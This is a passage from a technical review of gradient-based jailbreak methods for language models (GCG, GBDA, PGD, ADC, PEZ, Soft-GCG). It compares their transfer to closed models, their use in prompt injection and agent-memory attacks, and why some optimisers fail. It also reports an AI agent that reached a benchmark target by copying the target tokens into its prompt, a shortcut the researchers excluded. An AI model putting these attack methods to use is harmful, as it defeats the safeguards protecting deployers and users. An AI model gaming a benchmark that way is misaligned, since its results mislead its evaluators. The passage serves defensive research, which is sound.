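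The two studies also used different model versions and requests. Zou and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, and Mazeika and colleagues tested versions from June. In between, Zou and colleagues had shared their results with the companies and expected their published examples to stop working. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material, which the attacks seldom obtained.

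Zou and colleagues also relied partly on human judges and Mazeika and colleagues on automatic classifiers. The choice of judge can greatly change a result. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on a small Qwen model. They measured a 93.3% success rate when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the same attack.

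In HarmBench, adding a suffix to a direct request barely raised compliance on some models. GPT-4 complied with about 21% of requests without a suffix and 22.0% with one. On Claude 2, the rate rose from about 2% to 2.7%. Only GPT-3.5 became clearly more compliant, from 21.3% to 38.9%. The low rates on Claude may partly reflect filters in Anthropic's interface, which Mazeika and colleagues couldn't switch off.

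### Over-fitting to the source model

A lower loss on the source model doesn't always mean better transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models for 500 steps. In the first half, the loss fell sharply and the suffix succeeded more often on closed models. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the suffix succeeded less often on the closed models. The later steps apparently fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the open models that the closed ones didn't share. An attacker who only wants transfer may therefore do better to stop early, but can't tell when to stop without testing on another model.

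Universal suffixes, which have to work in many situations, seem less prone to over-fitting. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Suffixes fitted to a single task on Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model but only 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. Universal suffixes succeeded less often on Qwen3-4B (47.5%) but more often on Qwen3-32B (36.0%). The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, all chosen because the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B, so the exact figures are uncertain and would be lower for a random selection.

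*Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction even between open models and copies of them with a small set of additional trained weights. But those weights were a defence meant to disrupt suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have the same effect.

### Transfer to newer models

Suffixes optimised on small open models still work on GPT-3.5 but mostly fail on later closed models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded in 98% of single attempts on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated attempts raised these rates only to 99%, 15% and 2%. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a universal suffix fitted on Vicuna 7B with a newer search method succeeded in 82% of cases on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low.

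In the prompt-injection tests, suffixes optimised on Qwen succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, with success rates of 1.9% for single-task suffixes and 7.7% for universal ones. All these models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

The 98% on GPT-3.5 is more than twice HarmBench's figure, which shows how much such rates depend on the experiment. Results for direct GCG attacks also vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates on Llama 2 7B from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread mainly to randomness in the search. Part of the spread, however, comes from differences between the tests. Zou and colleagues got the 88% by testing one suffix on the 25 requests they had fitted it to, while their suffixes for individual requests succeeded 56% of the time.

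Other kinds of text can transfer much better. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) combined a written prompt with a suffix found on GPT-4 by random search. The combination succeeded on 98% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku, 100% to Claude 3 Sonnet and 0% to Claude 3 Opus. The written prompt may account for much of the success.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) is a more recent example and covers attacks on the stored memory of AI agents. Prompts optimised on GPT-5-mini succeeded on GPT-5 in 70% of cases with one type of memory, 35% with another, and 5% or fewer with the rest. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 are closely related, so this is an easier test than transferring prompts from Qwen to GPT-5. Still, these results mean the failure of GCG suffixes on GPT-5 is not evidence that the model resists transferred attacks in general.

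### Sampling from a learned distribution

Some recent attacks again draw many texts from a distribution, as GBDA did. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a small generative network on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three open models. They then drew new suffixes from the network and tried them on other models. For 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, at least one suffix worked. These rates were more than twice those of the best competing method with the same number of samples.

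Drawing more suffixes raises the success rate, but the quality of the generator also matters. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) also samples suffixes from a trained generator. With 200 suffixes per request, it had a 12% success rate on GPT-4, up from 6% for an earlier version of the generator.

SALSA's network chooses each token based on the ones before it, whereas GBDA draws every position independently. The network also learns from many successful suffixes originally found by GCG. SALSA's success is therefore evidence that sampling can transfer attacks, but it doesn't support GBDA's way of finding the distribution.

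Rajput and Subramanyam offer a mathematical reason why sampling should work. Let $J(s)$ be the share of requests on which suffix $s$ succeeds, and let $\text{Succ}(p)$ be the average of $J(s)$ over suffixes drawn from a distribution $p$. If $p_A$ is the distribution of the training suffixes and $p_\theta$ that of the generated ones, then

$$|\text{Succ}(p_\theta) - \text{Succ}(p_A)| \leq \|p_\theta - p_A\|_{\text{TV}}$$

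The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of suffixes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no suffix in common.

The inequality is correct but guarantees little about new suffixes. The training distribution gives them zero probability, so if half of the network's output is new, the distance is at least 0.5, and the inequality allows the average success rate to be 50 points lower than that of the training suffixes. If all of the output is new, the inequality guarantees nothing. The evidence that the new suffixes work comes from the experiments.

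### Why some suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues' suffixes may have worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on image models transfer more easily when one model has learned from another's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suspect the same effect here. They suggest testing this by training similar models on the outputs of Claude and GPT-4. They found that suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of closed models, but an average doesn't show whether those suffixes worked especially well on Claude, as they should if the hypothesis is right.

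In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models for an explanation of suffix transfer. They used GCG to create 10,000 suffixes on each of four open chat models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried them on the other requests.

Their analysis relies on a model's refusal direction. To find it, they averaged the model's internal activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector $v$ to the activations tends to make a model refuse, and subtracting it tends to make the model comply. If $a$ is the activation for a request alone and $a'$ the activation for the request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

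$$\Delta = a^\top v - a'^\top v$$

A larger push was associated with more successful transfer on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. A suffix was hardly more likely to work on a new request that resembled its original one, and this similarity alone explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

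Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, often worked on Qwen, but suffixes optimised on Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2. This may help explain why suffixes from small open models fail on newer closed models, which tend to be harder to attack.

Rajput and Subramanyam describe a related finding by Ben-Tov and colleagues. The suffixes that work on the most requests are the ones that most strongly influence the final chat markers, just before the reply begins. The model forms its first word at that point, so a suffix that dominates those positions can have much the same effect whatever the request.

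Ball and colleagues tested whether a strong push away from refusal helps cause an attack to succeed or only accompanies success. They changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the share of suffix and request combinations that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% with the best setting, but it fell below 1.4% when the reward was too strong. This suggests that the push contributes to transfer. However, the gain was small, and they measured it across requests on one model, so it doesn't show that the same change would help a suffix work on a different model.

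## Later relaxation methods and why GBDA fails on large models

GBDA's failures on chat models could mean that blending tokens is a bad way to search for adversarial text, or only that GBDA does it badly. Several later methods also relax the choice of tokens, and some work about as well as GCG.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) compared GBDA, GCG and a new relaxation method on harmful requests to Vicuna 7B. After 60 seconds per request, GBDA had succeeded on 40%, GCG on 83% and the new method on 87%. GBDA and the new method both ran at 28 to 29 steps per second, so each took about 1,700 steps per request. A general weakness of relaxation should have affected both, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

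### Five possible causes

Researchers have suggested, or their results suggest, at least five reasons for GBDA's failures. Each predicts something different about other methods.

| Possible cause | What should follow if it explains the failures |
|---|---|
| The relaxation gap makes the loss on blends misleading | Methods that compute the loss on real tokens should succeed |
| Random sampling makes the gradients noisy | Relaxations without random samples should succeed, and those with them should fail |
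| The target string tolerates no wrong token | All relaxations should fail on exact targets |
| The search starts at random, far from any solution | Other relaxations that start at random should fail too |
| Researchers who ran GBDA as a baseline chose poor settings | Careful tuning should make GBDA competitive |

Exact targets are hard to hit because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a target has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting the whole string is only 35%. The attacker's own tokens have the same problem. If GBDA's table gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 positions, a draw produces the intended text 12% of the time. At 0.5 per position, it does so about once in a million draws. An attack on a classifier often still works when a draw contains a stray replacement.

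Sampling noise is also likely to be worse on a chat model. The search starts at random, so at first each soft sample gives the most weight to different random tokens. The gradient therefore comes from a new blend of tokens at every step, and averaging a few samples removes only part of the variation.

### PEZ and gradients at real tokens

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) introduced PEZ, which computes every loss on real tokens. PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each vector, runs the model on those tokens, and computes the gradient at those tokens. It then uses that gradient to update the continuous vectors. Wen and colleagues took the idea from methods for training neural networks whose weights can have only a few values.

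The continuous copy lets small steps add up. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves the vector by 0.1 towards 1. A method that rounds after every step goes from 0 to 0.1, rounds back to 0, and never reaches the other token. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, so after six steps it reaches 0.6 and switches to the other token.

PEZ therefore has no relaxation gap in its loss, and it draws no random samples during the search. It still does not do much better than GBDA, so neither problem alone seems to explain GBDA's failures. In the Trojan Detection Challenge experiments, the two methods' outputs matched the targets about equally badly. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, also found that PEZ performed poorly against chat models.

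PEZ, however, may fail for a different reason, which is that it uses the gradient at one token to decide whether to move to another that may be far away. HotFlip's linear estimate has the same weakness. If the gradient at token A points towards token B, but B is worse, the gradient at B may point back towards A. PEZ can then switch between them without finding a third token that is better than both. GCG avoids this by computing the true loss of a swap before making it.

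Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to find useful prompts, not to attack chat models, and it does that reasonably well. On a sentiment task with GPT-2, its prompts raised accuracy from 80.8% to about 88%, while continuous vectors that didn't have to match real tokens reached 93.4%. Restricting prompts to real tokens therefore still loses some accuracy, even when the search accounts for that restriction throughout.

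### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues' method, projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts the token weights directly instead of adjusting scores that a softmax converts to weights. After each gradient step, it moves the weights at each position to the nearest values that are non-negative and sum to one. A second projection limits how evenly the weights can be spread across tokens. PGD then takes the token with the highest weight at each position, computes the loss on the resulting text, and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far.

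When PGD moves to the nearest valid list, it sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose a step leaves four tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. PGD subtracts 0.2 from each and replaces negative results with zero, giving 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so GBDA's blends always contain a little of every token. In one example on Falcon 7B Instruct, PGD reduced the number of tokens with nonzero weight from about 65,000 per position to about 10.

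The limit on mixing uses the Gini index, which for a list of weights $p$ is

$$S(p) = 1 - \sum_{j} p_j^2$$

The index is 0 when one token has all the weight, 0.5 when two tokens share it equally and 0.9 when ten do. PGD lowers the maximum allowed index during the search, which forces the weight onto fewer tokens.

GBDA has no such limit, even at a low temperature. Geisler and colleagues point out that the Gumbel-softmax can produce nearly one-hot samples from a table that still spreads its probability over many tokens. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, every low-temperature sample looks like a real token, but the token varies between samples, and choosing the most probable one is arbitrary.

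Geisler and colleagues tested PGD with and without the limit on mixing. Its average loss on Vicuna was 0.078 with the limit and 0.085 without it, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so the difference could be due to chance. They conclude that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation. But PGD both replaces GBDA's softmax and removes its random noise, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

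Unlike GBDA, PGD can also change the number of tokens. A number between 0 and 1 for each position controls how strongly the model attends to that token, so the search can gradually add or remove it. Allowing the number of tokens to change made little difference to the loss on Vicuna (0.092 without it and 0.085 with it).

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, adds that PGD caps the size of each token's gradient so that occasional very large gradients don't disrupt Adam. Unstable gradients can therefore be a problem even without random sampling.

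### How much better tuning helped GBDA

Geisler and colleagues tested GBDA more fairly than most, trying 256 combinations of settings for it and 128 for PGD. Half of the GBDA combinations used a gradually changing temperature. Better tuning may explain part of why GBDA had a 40% success rate on Vicuna in their tests, compared with the 4% that Zou and colleagues reported. But GBDA still did less than half as well as PGD, so poor settings can't fully explain its weak results.

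The 40% figure probably overstates GBDA's success. Geisler and colleagues judged success by checking for refusal phrases, so a confused or irrelevant reply could count as a success. They also report that GBDA barely gave the target reply a meaningful probability, and they describe it as "virtually unable to fool aligned LLMs". Many of the replies counted as successes may therefore have only lacked the usual refusal wording.

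Vicuna was also an easy target. GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, so it took only about 18 steps in 60 seconds, compared with the 500 Zou and colleagues had given it, yet it succeeded on 83% of requests. The time limit favoured PGD and GBDA, whose steps are much faster, so the result shows that PGD is faster than GCG but not that it finds better texts when both have plenty of time.

### Dense-to-sparse optimisation

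Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, developed ADC, which starts with blends of the whole vocabulary and gradually restricts them to a few tokens. The restriction depends on progress. If the model still mispredicts $w$ tokens of the target, each position may blend about

$$S = e^{w}$$

tokens. With ten wrong tokens, the limit is about 22,000, which is little restriction for a vocabulary of 32,000. With five wrong, it is 148, and with two wrong, about 7. When the model predicts the whole target correctly, each position has to settle on a single token. If the restriction makes the model mispredict a target token again, the limit rises and the search regains some freedom.

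Hu and colleagues introduced this rule because converting dense blends directly to real tokens made the loss rise sharply. That rise is good evidence that the relaxation gap exists on chat models. ADC's results show that a search can start with dense blends and still end at working text.

ADC is also a test of the explanation based on random starts. Its starting token weights are a softmax of random draws from a normal distribution. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the heaviest token at each position typically has about a thousandth of the weight, compared with about a tenth in a GBDA soft sample with equal scores. ADC therefore starts from an even less text-like input than GBDA, though it can run several starts in parallel and stop when one succeeds.

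With 16 starts, ADC needs about 93% as much computation as GCG. Hu and colleagues report that ADC had the highest success rate on seven of eight models on HarmBench. On the version of Zephyr that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG, ADC succeeded in 26.5% of cases, while earlier attacks that optimise tokens had almost no success. Hu and colleagues also combined ADC with GCG because ADC slows down once the loss is low. This suggests that a relaxed search is good at finding a promising region, and token swaps are better at lowering the loss from there.

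### Does the softmax trap the search?

Hu and colleagues avoided a softmax because they think it makes the search get stuck. With a softmax, an unlikely token's score has a tiny gradient, so the token can hardly regain weight even if it would now be useful. ADC adjusts the weights directly, so a token with zero weight can still have a large gradient and return to the blend.

In GBDA, Adam largely offsets these tiny gradients, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because the gradients for unlikely tokens also vary greatly with the Gumbel noise. A token may get a noticeable weight in one sample and almost none in the next hundred. The softmax may therefore contribute to GBDA's failure, but a direct test would have to change the softmax while keeping the noise and the optimiser the same.

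### Exponentiated gradient descent

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, keep each row a valid list of probabilities by multiplying its entries instead of adding to them. If $x_k$ is the weight of token $k$, $g_k$ the gradient for that weight and $\eta$ the step size, the new weight is

$$x_k' = \frac{x_k \, e^{-\eta g_k}}{\sum_j x_j \, e^{-\eta g_j}}$$

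Multiplying by a positive number can't make a weight negative, and dividing by the sum makes the row add up to 1. Suppose "good", "fine" and "bad" have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with gradients of 1, −1 and 0. With $\eta = 0.5$, the new weights are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, so one step makes "fine" the heaviest token.

This method is closely related to GBDA's softmax. If the weights are written as a softmax of scores, each update subtracts $\eta g_k$ from the score of token $k$. The update leaves out the factor that shrinks GBDA's gradient when a token is unlikely, so an unlikely token's score can change as fast as a likely one's, even without Adam. If the method works well, the softmax alone can't explain why GBDA fails, and the way GBDA computes its steps becomes a more likely cause.

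Biswas and colleagues report that their method had higher success rates on five open models than GCG, their own reimplementation of PGD, and a method that optimises embeddings freely. They didn't compare it with GBDA. Like PGD, their method checks the most likely real tokens after each step and keeps the best text. It also uses penalties that push the weights towards a single token.

They prove that the search converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover models with certain common components, or the version with Adam that they used in practice. The theorem also applies only to the loss on blends of tokens, so it doesn't guarantee that the real tokens chosen at the end will work.

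### Random targets with equal compute

*Claudini* tests the search alone by having each method force a model to output 10 randomly chosen tokens. Each method could choose 15 tokens, with no other text in the prompt, and had the same amount of compute. Random tokens have no meaning that an attack could exploit, and the model has no reason to refuse them. A solution should also exist, because 15 tokens leave room for the target and an instruction to repeat it.

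GBDA had the 24th-lowest average loss of the 33 earlier methods tested with their original settings. The table compares it with the other ranked relaxation methods described above and with GCG.

| Method | Rank among 33 | Average loss on five models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 9 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 10 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | 24 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 25 | 11.21 |

PGD and ADC did as well as GCG on average. PGD had a lower loss than GCG on two of the five models, and ADC on three. This is strong evidence that relaxation can handle exact targets, since the ten target tokens had no synonyms or acceptable alternatives. But relaxation doesn't guarantee a good result, because the two lowest-ranked methods, Reg-Relax and COLD-Attack, also search in a continuous space.

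The researchers then had AI agents design new search algorithms. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.26 on targets that weren't used to develop it. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, reached 2.45 in the paper's main comparison, though the appendix lists another tuned method at 2.24. If these are average losses per token, a loss of 0.26 means that each target token typically had a probability of 77%, compared with 9% at 2.45 and about one in 70,000 at 11.17, GBDA's loss on the same model.

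The 0.26 algorithm is a modified version of ADC. An agent running another model, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at nearly the same modification and reached 0.24. Both agents could read the code and results of the earlier methods, so they didn't invent relaxation themselves, but both built on ADC when they could have built on GCG.

The advantage was smaller on other models. Averaged over all five models, the best agent-designed algorithms had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. On Llama 2 7B, tuned GCG reached a loss of 3.05, lower than all ten agent-designed algorithms in the published results, so relaxation does not produce the best search on every model.

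### What the failed variants suggest

Small changes to ADC could make it much less effective. One variant changed the temperature during the search and used a straight-through estimator, which runs the model on real tokens but applies the resulting gradient to the weights of the blend, much as PEZ does with its continuous vectors. The variant's loss on Qwen was 11.9, almost the same as PEZ's 11.98 and slightly worse than GBDA's.

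This result again suggests that removing the relaxation gap from the loss isn't enough. It is weak evidence, because the agent tried the variant only once and didn't tune it. The variant also changed the temperature schedule, which may have caused the failure.

In another variant, the agent replaced ADC's rule for restricting the blends with one based on how mixed each position was, and the loss was 12.1. Both rules reduce the mixing, but ADC's does so only as the model gets more of the target right. Restricting the blends before the search has found a good region may commit it to bad tokens.

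Automatic tuning on Qwen lowered ADC's loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24, but the same settings raised its loss on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. Settings for a relaxation method may therefore work on one model and fail on another, so a relaxation method used as a baseline could easily perform poorly even when the code is correct.

GBDA was probably tuned as well. The researchers ran 100 tuning trials for each of 25 methods, which they chose mainly by average loss, and GBDA ranked high enough that it should have been included. They later reported results for 12 of the tuned methods, but not for GBDA.

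The experiment also gives an extreme example of how much the starting point can matter. An agent running GPT-5.5 put the 10 target tokens among the 15 free ones before starting its search, and reached a loss of 0.04. The researchers excluded this result because it came from the shortcut rather than a better search. However, PGD and ADC's results show that a relaxation can make considerable progress without a good starting point.

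### When vectors don't map to tokens

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* freely optimises a vector to make reasoning models continue thinking until they reach their length limit. The vector did so every time in a preliminary test, but replacing it with the nearest real token removed the effect.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they added random noise to the vector during the search, hoping to find a region wide enough to include a real token. The search converged even when the noise was about ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but the token nearest the resulting vector still failed. Second, they moved the vector to the nearest token every 300 steps and then resumed the search. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't get smaller.

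These failures are limited evidence about GBDA. The tests used a single vector, so they allowed only one real token, and perhaps no token in the vocabulary has the desired effect. In that case, a better search wouldn't help. With 20 tokens, there are far more possible texts, so one that works is more likely to exist. GBDA's blends also stay between the embeddings of real tokens, whereas a freely optimised vector can move anywhere.

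*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* makes the broader claim that continuous methods struggle to force specific replies because converting a continuous solution to tokens loses the precision gained during the search. The paper says this in its discussion of earlier work and does not present it as an experimental result. The claim describes GBDA well, but the random-target results contradict it for continuous methods in general.

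### Newer versions of the Gumbel-softmax search

The relaxation gap also appears in Gumbel-softmax attacks on classifiers. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out that a blend can fool a classifier while its most likely tokens do not. They therefore add a second loss, computed on those tokens, to the usual loss on the blend. The loss on the blend helps the search explore, and the second loss favors real tokens that fool the classifier.

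Soft-GCG, by Cakar and colleagues, applies the Gumbel-softmax to chat models. Despite its name, it searches more like GBDA than GCG. The main difference from GBDA is that the temperature starts high and falls until each blend is almost a single token. Soft-GCG then takes the highest-scoring token at each position. The attacker can use the resulting text directly or as a starting point for GCG.

Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG was 33 times as fast as standard GCG and succeeded more often. They conclude that gradually lowering the temperature can overcome the gap. If so, a relaxation that uses Gumbel noise and a softmax can still work on chat models, and GBDA's fixed temperature of 1 is a strong candidate for why GBDA fails on them.

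Geisler and colleagues' results make that explanation less certain. They tried 128 configurations of GBDA with a changing temperature, and the best succeeded on only 40% of requests. Soft-GCG also differs in other ways that could account for some of the improvement. For example, one version replaces the usual loss with a margin loss that gives extra weight to the first token of the reply. Larger models resisted Soft-GCG within the available computing budget, so its success on small models may not carry over.

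### Relaxation or GBDA's version of it

GBDA seems to fail mostly because of how it implements relaxation. PGD and ADC also blend tokens, start at random and aim at exact strings, yet they match GCG on random targets under equal compute. SODA's success at recovering unknown inputs in tests with known solutions also supports this explanation. Relaxation does create a gap between blended and real tokens, but several methods can overcome it.

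The evidence for the five causes is uneven:

- Poor settings are the most directly tested cause. Tuning probably helped GBDA on Vicuna but left it far behind PGD.
- Random starts and exact targets make the problem harder for every method. Other relaxations cope with both, so neither explains why GBDA does so much worse.
- The relaxation gap is real, and Hu and colleagues measured its effect on the loss. PEZ's failure suggests that computing the loss on real tokens isn't enough to fix it.
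- Noisy gradients remain a conjecture. PGD and ADC do better without random samples, but they change other parts of the search too, and Soft-GCG reportedly works with the noise.

When each method tests real text may matter as much as any of these differences. PGD, ADC and exponentiated gradient descent all test real tokens after every step and keep the best text or stop when one works. The original GBDA tests real texts only after it has finished fitting the table, so it can lose a good text that appears halfway through the search. Soft-GCG's results suggest that constant checking isn't essential if the blends gradually turn into real tokens, but GBDA at a fixed temperature neither checks during the search nor gradually turns its blends into real tokens.

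Model size is a less convincing explanation, because GBDA had already done badly at producing chosen phrases with GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. In the random-target experiment, GBDA's loss was 7.08 on Gemma 2 2B and 13.36 on Gemma 7B, but GCG's loss also rose, from 1.78 to 5.04, so larger models may be harder to control by any of these methods. The two Gemma models also belong to different generations, so size may not be the only reason for the higher losses.

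To find out which part of GBDA is responsible, researchers would have to change one part at a time on the same chat model: remove the noise, lower the temperature, replace the softmax, or check real tokens throughout. They would also need to record the loss on both blends and real tokens, as Gaiński and Bałazy did for BERT. If both losses stayed high, the search would be failing before the relaxation gap could matter.
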